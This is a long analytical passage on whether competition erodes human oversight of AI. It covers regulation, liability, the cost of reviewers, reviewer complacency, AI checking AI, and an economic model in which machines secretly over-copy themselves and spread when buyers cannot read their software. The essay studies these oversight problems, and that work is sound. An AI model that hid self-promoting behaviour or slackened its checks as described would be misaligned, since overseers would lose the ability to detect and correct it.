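One objection to compulsory oversight is that companies will move to a country without it. The AI Act partly prevents this by covering anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer that moves its office to Singapore still has to comply or give up its European customers. The law has much less control over a foreign manufacturer that lets AI run its factories and exports the goods. If oversight adds a lot to the cost of running a factory, European manufacturers could still lose business to such companies.

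Companies may also comply only on paper. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the complaint that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea". A person with a stop button may never have time to use it, and a reviewer with enough time may still miss errors. Inspectors can at least check reviewers' working conditions. If a reviewer handles 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 29 seconds, an inspector can find that in the records without understanding the AI.

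Enforcement also has to cost offenders more than they gain. In the earlier example of two competing companies, a law requiring board reviews would benefit both. But a company that secretly stopped its reviews would gain $2 million a year, so the expected fine has to exceed that. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine itself has to exceed $10 million.

Even perfect enforcement of Article 14 would decide only who supervises the AI, not whether it squeezes suppliers.

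### Making companies pay for harm

Liability law can turn an externality, a harm that falls on others, into a cost for the AI's buyer. Suppose the invoice AI saves its owner $6,000 by paying small suppliers late, and the delay costs the suppliers $10,000. Without liability, the owner gains $6,000. If the owner has to compensate the suppliers in full, it loses $4,000 overall and will want an AI that pays on time. Developers then have a reason to build one, and it can win customers even if nobody cares more about the suppliers than before.

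This works only if the victims claim compensation. If one supplier in four does so, the owner expects to pay $2,500 and still gains $3,500 by paying late. A court could restore the full incentive by awarding four times the loss. Under a negligence rule, victims also have to show that the company was careless, which is hard when even the developer can't explain what the AI did. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless.

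Liability also depends on which kinds of harm the law recognises. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lets individuals claim for harm caused by a defect, such as injury or property damage, without proving carelessness. A small company that runs short of cash because an AI paid it late would have to claim under some other law.

Armstrong and colleagues leave liability out of their model, but it is easy to add. Let the winner pay a penalty $L$ if its AI causes a disaster. Winning instead of losing is now worth $se - (1-s)L$, and each cut in safety costs $(1+L)/n$ instead of $1/n$. The equilibrium becomes

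$$s = \frac{\mu(1+L)/n + L}{e + L}$$

For the two hostile teams with $\mu = 1$, a penalty worth half the prize raises safety from 50% to 83%, and one equal to the prize raises it to 100%.

The main objection is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an AI has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so a safety measure that removes the risk for $100,000 a year is worth buying. But a company with assets of $20 million can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. It will skip the measure and leave victims to bear the rest of the harm. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no court left to award damages or company left to pay them.

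Compulsory insurance helps with the first problem. If the law requires cover for the full $500 million, the insurer has to charge at least $500,000 a year, but may charge almost nothing for the risk once the company adopts the safety measure. The company then saves about $400,000 a year by being safe. A company with an unsafe product pays for the danger from the first day, before anything goes wrong. Insurers might also demand human checks, but only where they expect the checks to reduce claims. If the people doing the checks turned out to cause more accidents than they prevented, insurance would help to remove them.

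Insurers need to know which systems are dangerous, though, and a new kind of AI has no claims history. They also rely on accidents happening at different times. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, can expect about ten claims a year. If all the customers use the same model and its faults appear everywhere at once, the insurer may have 99 years with no claims and then 1,000 in one year. Governments can respond by pooling the cost among developers, as American law does among nuclear operators. Pooling makes cover possible, but only rules that apply before a disaster can address harm too large for anyone to pay for.

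### Agreements between countries

Victims may struggle to sue a developer in another country, and a government may hesitate to place burdens on its own companies that foreign ones don't face. Several governments tried to address these problems in late 2026.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, was the most concrete result. The developers that signed it promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This doesn't cover copies of a freely downloadable model that other people run. The developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

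The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says it is open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared limit on acceptable risk.

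Britain's Manchester Compact was still a proposal. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants agreement on four "guardrails": AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check them; and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. The first guardrail covers both safety and human oversight, so a country could meet the oversight half even if the system it supervised was dangerous. Britain plans to seek agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

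The United States was taking a different approach. When the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*).

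Britain will also have to build on what the G20 has already agreed. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes principles, accepted by all the members in September, that recommend using each sector's existing rules where appropriate and new regulation only for novel considerations. Burnham could argue that self-improving AI is novel enough to need new regulation, but the principles don't commit anyone to agree.

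An agreement without the United States and China leaves out the home countries of most leading developers. In the race model, restraint by only some developers can still help, at least when there are two teams, despite the usual objection that it is pointless or lets the less careful win. Suppose a law publicly holds one team in the hostile pair with $\mu = 1$ to 90% safety while the other is free to choose. The free team does best at about 75% safety, because it no longer has to keep up with a reckless rival. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%. Even the regulated team succeeds about 33% of the time, up from 25% in the unregulated race.

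However, the regulated team wins 36% of races instead of 50%. A government that cares mostly about leading will not accept that, even though its own team would succeed more often. The benefit would also shrink with more competitors, because if the law bound one team out of five, the other four would still be racing one another.

Countries that do join can put pressure on the rest by controlling access to their markets. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in sales could save $500 million by skipping the agreed tests. If member countries buy a fifth of its output and it makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, losing them would cost it $800 million, so it would do better to run the tests. If they bought only a tenth, it would lose $400 million and might prefer to leave their markets.

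The Paris Call asks developers to disclose capabilities, but in the model, sharing that information sometimes increases the risk. With two hostile teams and $\mu = 2$, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities and 42% if both teams know them all. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs. Developers could share evidence about precautions widely and evidence about capabilities only with inspectors. Separating the two may be hard in practice, because a test of whether an AI can build a weapon provides evidence about both.

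### One developer instead of many

Another answer to the pressure of rivalry is to have only one developer. In the race model, a lone team has no reason to cut safety because it has no competitors. In Hendrycks's optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable, the fictional laboratory OpenMind dominates AI as Google has dominated search, so its researchers' intentions shape most of the world's advanced AI. The story also requires those researchers to be trustworthy, resist being corrupted by power and work tirelessly for everyone's benefit.

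A large market share would not be enough to make OpenMind's dominance last. Its low price discourages competitors but doesn't stop them, and somebody could still build a less constrained AI for the customers it turns away. Someone would need the power to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped create the race model, calls an arrangement with such power a "singleton". *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A dictatorship or a dominant AI could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world government or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

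Bostrom had already connected the idea to selection in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that unguided evolution might produce complex and intelligent life while eliminating everything people care about, and that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of beings prosper. This is the most ambitious form of the view that selection depends on conditions, since the policy would control those conditions everywhere and permanently.

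The obvious objection is that whoever controls the conditions may use them badly. The race model can't show this danger because it treats any AI that avoids disaster as a success, whatever its owner does with it. A perfectly obedient AI in the hands of a single company or ruler could produce the extreme concentration of power that Davidson considers much more likely than the disempowerment of all humans. Mistakes would also spread further if people had no competing AI for comparison. When OpenAI's chatbot began flattering people, they could compare it with a competitor's.

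Whether one developer is safer than several depends partly on how much damage a single dangerous AI can do. Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous AI. If one such AI is enough for catastrophe, the risk is 10% with one developer and 41% with five. But if the safe AIs can contain up to two dangerous ones, the risk with five developers is under 1%. People therefore have a reason to want few developers if they fear that a single AI could do irreversible harm, and many if they expect AIs to hold each other in check.

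Defenders of a singleton reply that it needn't mean rule by one person or company. Enforceable global rules could forbid a few very dangerous activities and leave everything else to competition, with courts and elections to restrain the enforcers. This answers part of the objection, but the enforcers would need to be stronger than anyone who might break the rules, and people who lost control of the enforcers would have nobody else to turn to.

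Hendrycks's institutional remedies lie between open competition and a single ruler. One is "goal subordination", or ranking an AI's own goals below those of the institution it serves. An AI that handles invoices would pursue low costs only as far as company policy allowed, and the company would pursue profit only as far as the law allowed. This helps if the institution has decent aims and can enforce them, but it does not protect a supplier whom the company has decided to squeeze.

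Another remedy is an "AI Leviathan", in which cooperating AIs act together against selfish ones. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used "Leviathan" for a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Someone would have to keep funding the AI version, since an AI that spends its time on policing earns less than one that spends it on growing. If the police AIs had to compete for customers as other AIs do, the selection that Hendrycks describes would weaken them too. A tax on all AI companies could protect them, but a government would have to collect it.

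Hendrycks therefore includes regulation among his remedies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote with Mazeika and Woodside, also recommends human oversight of important decisions, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Public control would take the most powerful systems out of commercial competition, but it would not end rivalry between the governments that would then run them.

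## What human oversight costs and what it adds

Unless the law requires a company to have people check its AI, the company will compare what each check costs with what it saves. If checks usually cost more than they save, competition favours companies that drop them, as Branwen expects. If they usually save more, a company that drops them loses money and its rivals have no reason to copy it.

### When a reviewer pays

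Suppose an AI does a task and a person checks the result before anyone uses it. Whether the company gains from the check depends on five quantities:

- $r$, the cost of reviewing one task, including any delay;
- $p$, the share of tasks in which the AI makes a harmful error;
- $d$, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches;
- $H$, the harm that an uncaught error does, in dollars;
- $s$, the share of that harm that falls on the company itself.

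On average, a review saves the company $p \times d \times s \times H$ and costs it $r$. A company that wants only profit will therefore keep the reviewer if

$$H > \frac{r}{p \times d \times s}$$

With invented figures of $4 for a review and a reviewer who catches 75% of errors, the harm per error has to exceed these amounts:

| Situation | Error rate | Company's share of harm | Review pays if an error does more than |
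|---|---|---|---|
| Company bears all the harm | 2% | 100% | $267 |
| Company bears half the harm | 2% | 50% | $533 |
| Better AI, company bears all the harm | 0.2% | 100% | $2,667 |

Better AI weakens a company's financial case for human review, because the reviewer costs the same but has fewer errors to catch. If an error does $1,000 of harm and the better AI handles 1,000 tasks, review costs $4,000 and prevents about $1,500 of harm. Dropping review is then a net gain for society, provided a dollar saved counts for as much as a dollar of harm.

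When part of the harm from errors falls on others, a company can save money by dropping reviews that are worth their cost to society as a whole. Suppose an AI makes errors 2% of the time and each error does $400 of harm. Each $4 review prevents $6 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But a company that bears half the harm saves only $3, so it will drop the review. The same happens for any error that does between $267 and $533 of harm. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, the upper end of that range rises to $2,667.

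The formula holds only if reviewers never introduce errors into correct work. Suppose a clerk wrongly changes 1% of the correct invoices, and each wrong change does as much harm as an error by the AI. If the AI's error rate is 2%, the clerk prevents 15 errors in 1,000 invoices and adds about ten. At 0.2%, the clerk prevents one or two and still adds about ten, so the company would be better off without the check even if the clerk worked for free.

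### What a check costs

Reviewing a long piece of work can cost far more than $4. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes ($361) to do the work, and experts took 109 minutes ($86) to assess a model's version. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals, but once an expert had reviewed its output and redone whatever was unsatisfactory, the whole process was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster than unaided work.

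In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, even if every GPT-5 answer were good enough to use. At $86 a review, the threshold in the invented example rises from $267 to $5,733. These figures support the view that oversight is a heavy burden in a competitive market, but companies also review their human staff's work, a cost that *GDPval* left out. A company that switches from people to AI may already be paying for much of the checking.

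The burden also varies with the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with regulated companies, points out that when an AI copies details out of documents, checking the result takes much less effort than producing it, so the AI pays for itself even if a person reviews everything. In work that is mostly judgement, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, and full review can cancel the savings.

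Reviewers can also choose how long to look. In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability $q$, and a reviewer who looks for $V$ minutes finds it with probability $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Repairing an error takes $R$ minutes, and missing it costs $c$ minutes later. The reviewer who minimises the total stops checking altogether once the AI's error rate falls below

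$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

With $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$, the best plan is to check each draft for about 12 minutes if the AI errs in 10% of drafts, and for about four minutes if it errs in 2%. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer uses the AI's improvement to save time. Better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until the reviewer stops checking. This result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that the error rate drifts under other curves.

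### Whether people improve on the AI

A reviewer who knows less than the AI may not improve its work at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$).

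The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse ($g = -0.54$). Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

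Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, an arrangement close to having a human in the loop.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find new studies of generative AI and extract the results. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers and showed much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, performed better alone ($g = -0.35$). The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself.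 Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

Professionals also have trouble combining their judgement with an AI's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them when judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the predictions were confident but got worse when they were uncertain, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen in the same image. The researchers concluded that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the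 AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

The clinical history improved the diagnoses, so the radiologists contributed information that the AI lacked. A hospital that removed them would have lost that information, at least until somebody gave it to the AI.

People and AI can also do better together if neither sees the other's answer first. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. This is good evidence that human judgement still adds accuracy in medicine, but weaker evidence for ordinary review, in which one person checks an answer the AI has already given. Getting several independent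 opinions per case also costs more than a single check.

### Reviewing the work of agents

A reviewer has more to check when an AI agent completes a long job than when a model makes a single prediction. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured something very close to $d$. They gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

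Participants fixed the silent fault in 28% of tasks in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had done, in 51% in the second. In the invented example with a $4 review and a 2% error rate, the threshold would rise from $267 to about $720 at the first-round detection rate and $390 at the second-round rate. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

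A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small and come from a laboratory, and most participants were programmers of middling skill. Experienced reviewers at a software company might do much better, although they would also see many more faultless tasks in a row.

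Better displays may save people time without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer despite human supervision. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. In the formula, the new interface lowered $r$ and left $d$ about the same.

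*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from the finished output and need to supervise the work as it happens. That might raise $d$, but it would also raise $r$, since a person would have to follow a process that may take hours.

### Why reviewers get worse as AI gets better

As AI improves, $p$ changes and $d$ probably falls, because of automation bias and loss of skill. A company that recalculates the threshold using only the new $p$ will therefore probably get it wrong.

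The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* illustrates automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, with flight-simulator studies of professional pilots. About 55% of the time, the pilots failed to notice problems that the automatic system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts, even when the information they needed was in front of them. Rare errors are also harder to spot for reasons unrelated to trust. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking very accurate output can become more expensive.

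The radiologists in the experiment made the opposite mistake and trusted the AI too little. The kind of task may explain the difference. The radiologists formed their own opinion of the image, whereas someone who reviews finished code may not form one until something looks wrong.

Changes over time in a real hospital are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped looking as hard. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but few patients die because of a single misread scan, so mortality would not reveal a modest fall in vigilance.

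Carelessness can also be a sensible response to how employers pay. Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 75% of errors, and the employer pays a fixed amount for each correct result. If the AI errs in 2% of tasks, careful checking makes only an extra 1.5% of results correct, so the employer has to pay about $67 per correct result to make it worthwhile for the reviewer. If the AI errs in 0.2%, the employer has to pay about $667. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the results, the necessary pay grows without limit as errors become rarer, although some rules slow the rise.

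The proposed solution is to plant errors. If the employer puts a deliberate mistake into one task in 20 and pays the reviewer $27 for each one caught, being careful earns the reviewer about $1 per task, however good the AI is. The bonus costs the employer about the same. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, and the employer has to ensure that no planted error reaches a customer.

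The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes other responses a rational manager might choose. The company could let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. It could also use an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. Branwen's argument predicts that companies will let the AI work alone, but the other options show that competition doesn't force every company to do so.

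Loss of skill happens more slowly. People learn to judge contracts by drafting them, so reviewers get less practice when AI does the drafting. The World Economic Forum's article recommends that office workers regularly work without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The article supports this mainly with reasoning rather than measurements of reviewers before and after they began to use AI. Dissanayake and colleagues' small study shows why such a loss would matter. Its six beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, while its seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

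Competition could make the loss worse. A company that pays trainees to do work an AI could do bears the whole cost, but a rival can hire the trainees once they are skilled. Each company would like the industry to have good reviewers, but each has a reason to let others train them.

In the invented example, cutting the AI's error rate from 2% to 0.2% raised the threshold from $267 to $2,667. If $d$ also falls from 75% to 50%, the threshold rises to $4,000. If the company then doubles its spending on each review to keep $d$ at 50%, the threshold rises to $8,000.

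### Chess teams as a precedent

Chess has an unusually complete history of people working with machines that came to outplay them. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess," in which people and computers play as teams. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines. The field included grandmasters with computers, but the amateurs were skilled at questioning their programs and judging which one to believe. By Branwen's account, human mistakes increasingly decided such games from around 2007.

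On those dates, people still contributed something for about ten years after a machine beat the world champion. The end of that period is uncertain, because tournaments of this kind were rare and the human members differed greatly in skill. But the order of events fits Vaccaro and colleagues' results. People helped as long as they could recognise the programs' weaknesses, and began to do harm after that.

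Something similar may be happening faster elsewhere. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. The results for different arrangements were:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's assessment of every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
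| AI when it is confident, people when it is unsure | 74.9% |

It was worth having people assess the statements that GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, was unsure about. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the researchers estimate that the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. They based this estimate on the newer model's assessments and their existing measurements of people, without rerunning the experiment. Their participants were not professional fact-checkers.

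Chess is a poor guide to work in which the goal can change, because a chess player's goal is always to win. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working. The researchers expect user review to remain important for this reason, even as models improve. People may therefore still add something by saying what they want, long after they can no longer find the AI's mistakes.

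### Cheaper forms of oversight

A company could check a random sample, check only the risky cases, or have another AI do the checking, instead of checking everything or nothing.

Checking a random tenth of tasks cuts both the cost of review and the number of errors caught to a tenth, so the threshold in the invented example stays at $267. Sampling is worth more if finding one error lets the company fix a fault that would otherwise recur thousands of times. It also provides evidence about whether full review is still necessary. Lijo calculates that a company would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. By the same rule of thumb, it would need about three million clean drafts to be as confident that a disaster happens less than once in a million tasks, and a new version of the AI could make that evidence out of date.

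Reviewing only risky cases can be much more cost-effective than reviewing every case. Suppose the AI marks 10% of its tasks as doubtful, and these contain 80% of its errors. If the overall error rate is 2%, it is 16% among the marked tasks and about 0.4% among the rest. If a review costs $4 and has a 75% chance of catching an error, reviewing the marked tasks pays when an error does more than $33 of harm. Reviewing the rest pays only when an error does more than $1,200 of harm. A company whose errors cost it $500 each would therefore review only the marked tasks, leaving a fifth of the errors in tasks that no person checks.

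Those unmarked errors can matter a lot. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. If the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was meant to detect, 17 jurisdictions could meet their accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary review, which also covers cases without a flag, raised the number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error it was meant to detect, 21 jurisdictions could meet the target without ordinary review and 27 with it, so people were still finding errors outside the AI's scope.

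A company can also judge risk by the type of action, however confident the AI is. The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that booked tables and bought tickets online, handed control to the user for passwords and payment details. Such checks take little of the user's time because they are few, and they come where mistakes can do serious harm. But a person who approves a payment may not know that the agent picked the wrong supplier ten steps earlier.

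AI reviewers could make checking almost free. If a review costs 4 cents and the detection rate stays the same, the threshold falls from $267 to $2.67, and even a company that bears a small share of the harm has reason to check. But an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI it checks, and it can also be careless. Lijo had one AI check another's drafts, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave the correct error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they gave a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts.

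None of these methods necessarily removes human control. If people decide which cases are risky, read the results of the samples and can stop the system, they still control it, much as a manager controls a department without reading every letter. They lose control if the AI decides what to show them, or if stopping it has become so expensive that nobody would do it. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a practical limit for organisations in which a named person must answer for the results. Someone must also verify the AI reviewer's work, and however many AI reviewers there are, the last check falls to a person with limited time.

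A company may also keep people for reasons unrelated to catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list roles such as taking responsibility when things go wrong, slowing a process down, and being a "warm body", which preserves a job for a person. Someone kept mainly to take the blame may satisfy a regulator without catching any errors. Crootof and colleagues also warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without redesigning the system to make that possible.

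Approval records can't distinguish a reviewer who approves everything without checking from a good one. If a clerk approves 999 out of 1,000 invoices, the AI may be excellent or the clerk may not be looking. Planting errors in some invoices would show whether the clerk catches them.

### The trial that would settle it

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual. A better test would have working companies randomly assign similar tasks to full review, review of risky cases only, or no human review. Independent auditors would then examine the results without knowing which group they came from, and separately record the harm each error did to the company and to everyone else.

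Such a trial would measure the threshold directly, without separate estimates of $p$ and $d$. If dropping review saves $4 a task and lets 1.5 more errors through per 100 tasks, the threshold is $267. The auditors would need about 860 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 0.5%, or about 8,700 if the AI made a tenth as many errors. The trial should run for several years and through several versions of the AI, with planted errors to show whether the reviewers' detection rate was falling.

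If errors typically cost companies more than the threshold, oversight is a competitive advantage, and firms that drop it should lose money. If errors cost companies less than the threshold but cost society more than it, competition will lead companies to drop checks that people would be better off keeping. If even the total cost of errors is below the threshold, reviewers cost more than the harm they prevent, and keeping them needs another justification, such as preserving the ability to change what the AI is for.

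## Whether market prices can weed out misaligned machines

A company that dismisses its reviewers may still hope that market prices will protect it. If an AI wastes its owner's money, buyers should pay less for it, and it should spread more slowly. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether prices still have this effect when machines help to make the next generation of machines. They study one fault, hidden self-promotion, in which a machine puts slightly too much of its output into copies of itself. Their model does not include the cost of human reviewers.

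### An economy of machines that copy themselves

In this economy, machines and electricity produce output, and each unit of output becomes either a new machine or a consumer good. Machines last one generation, so some of the output must be used to replace them. Each firm runs one machine and controls only how much electricity it gets. The machine's software determines how the output is divided. A machine of type $h$ first makes up to $h$ copies of itself, including its software, and then turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. Robots that build robots would be a literal example, and Ely and Szentes also have in mind AI that helps to train AI.

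Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 units of electricity and that a machine with $e$ units produces $4e/(1+e)$ units of output. With 100 machines, each gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output. If they are all of type 1, half the output replaces the machines and people receive the other 100 units, the most this economy can provide. With 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces one unit of output, which is only enough to replace the machine, so people receive nothing.

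An equilibrium is a set of prices and plans in which no firm can earn more by changing its plan and everything for sale is sold. Because anyone can start a firm, profits are zero. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if machines with slightly different software, when too few to affect prices, can't multiply faster than the rest. Ordinary machines exactly replace themselves in equilibrium, so a variant spreads if it leaves more than one copy per generation.

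A type 1.01 machine makes 1% too many copies, which hardly matters in one generation. But as long as prices stay the same, 100 such machines become about 270 after 100 generations ($1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$), while the number of ordinary machines doesn't change.

### When buyers can read the software

With full transparency, buyers know every machine's type and can pay a different price for each. Suppose that goods, electricity and type 1 machines all cost $1 a unit. A firm with a type 1 machine spends $2 on the machine and its electricity, and earns $2 by selling a copy and a unit of goods.

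Now suppose buyers pay nothing for machines that make more than one copy. A firm can get a type 1.01 machine for free, but its copies are worthless and it makes only $0.99 worth of goods. The electricity costs $1, so the firm loses a cent. It does better to leave the machine unplugged, so the over-copying software dies out.

Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient equilibrium can be stable under prices like these, but transparency alone doesn't guarantee it. If every machine costs $1 whatever its type, the firm with the type 1.01 machine sells $1.01 worth of copies and $0.99 worth of goods, breaks even, and has no reason to unplug it. The over-copiers then spread even though buyers can see their type. It can even be sensible to pay $1 for one, as long as later buyers will pay $1 for its copies.

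### When all machines look the same

If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Any machine that makes more than one copy then multiplies faster than type 1, so the efficient equilibrium is unstable. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable equilibrium, people get no goods, as with the 300 machines above. Each machine then has just enough electricity to make one copy, so no change to its software can make it multiply faster. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets are efficient.

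The proof compares end states and doesn't trace the path between them. One plausible path begins when over-copying produces more machines than firms want. Firms can't tell the types apart, so they discard surplus type 1 and type 1.01 machines in equal proportion. Type 1.01 gradually becomes the norm. Type 1.02 then outgrows type 1.01, and so on until copying takes up all the output.

The end state also requires people to keep supplying all their electricity for nothing. Ely and Szentes let firms unplug machines, which they regard as a best case for humans, but they fix the total supply of electricity. In the end state, the price of electricity falls to zero and its owners have no goods to consume. Real owners would probably stop supplying it long before then. But one owner who withdrew would change very little, so owners would have to act together or have a government act for them.

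### When buyers get a noisy signal

Real AI falls between these extremes. Hadfield and Koh note that modern training methods leave an AI's goals opaque, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". But buyers can look at how a system has performed.

In the noisy version of the model, buyers see roughly how many machines the seller's machine produced, with an error of up to $a$ in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so buyers pay full price for any reading up to $1 + a$. Suppose they scrap everything with a higher reading, which is the harshest response available to them. A machine that makes $1 + d$ copies still spreads if

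$$(1 + d) \times P(\text{error} \le a - d) > 1$$

For example, let $a$ be 0.1, and suppose that small errors are common and that their likelihood falls in a straight line to zero at 0.1. The chance that a reading exposes the machine is then $d^2/(2a^2)$:

| Extra copies | Chance of exposure | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
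| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 |

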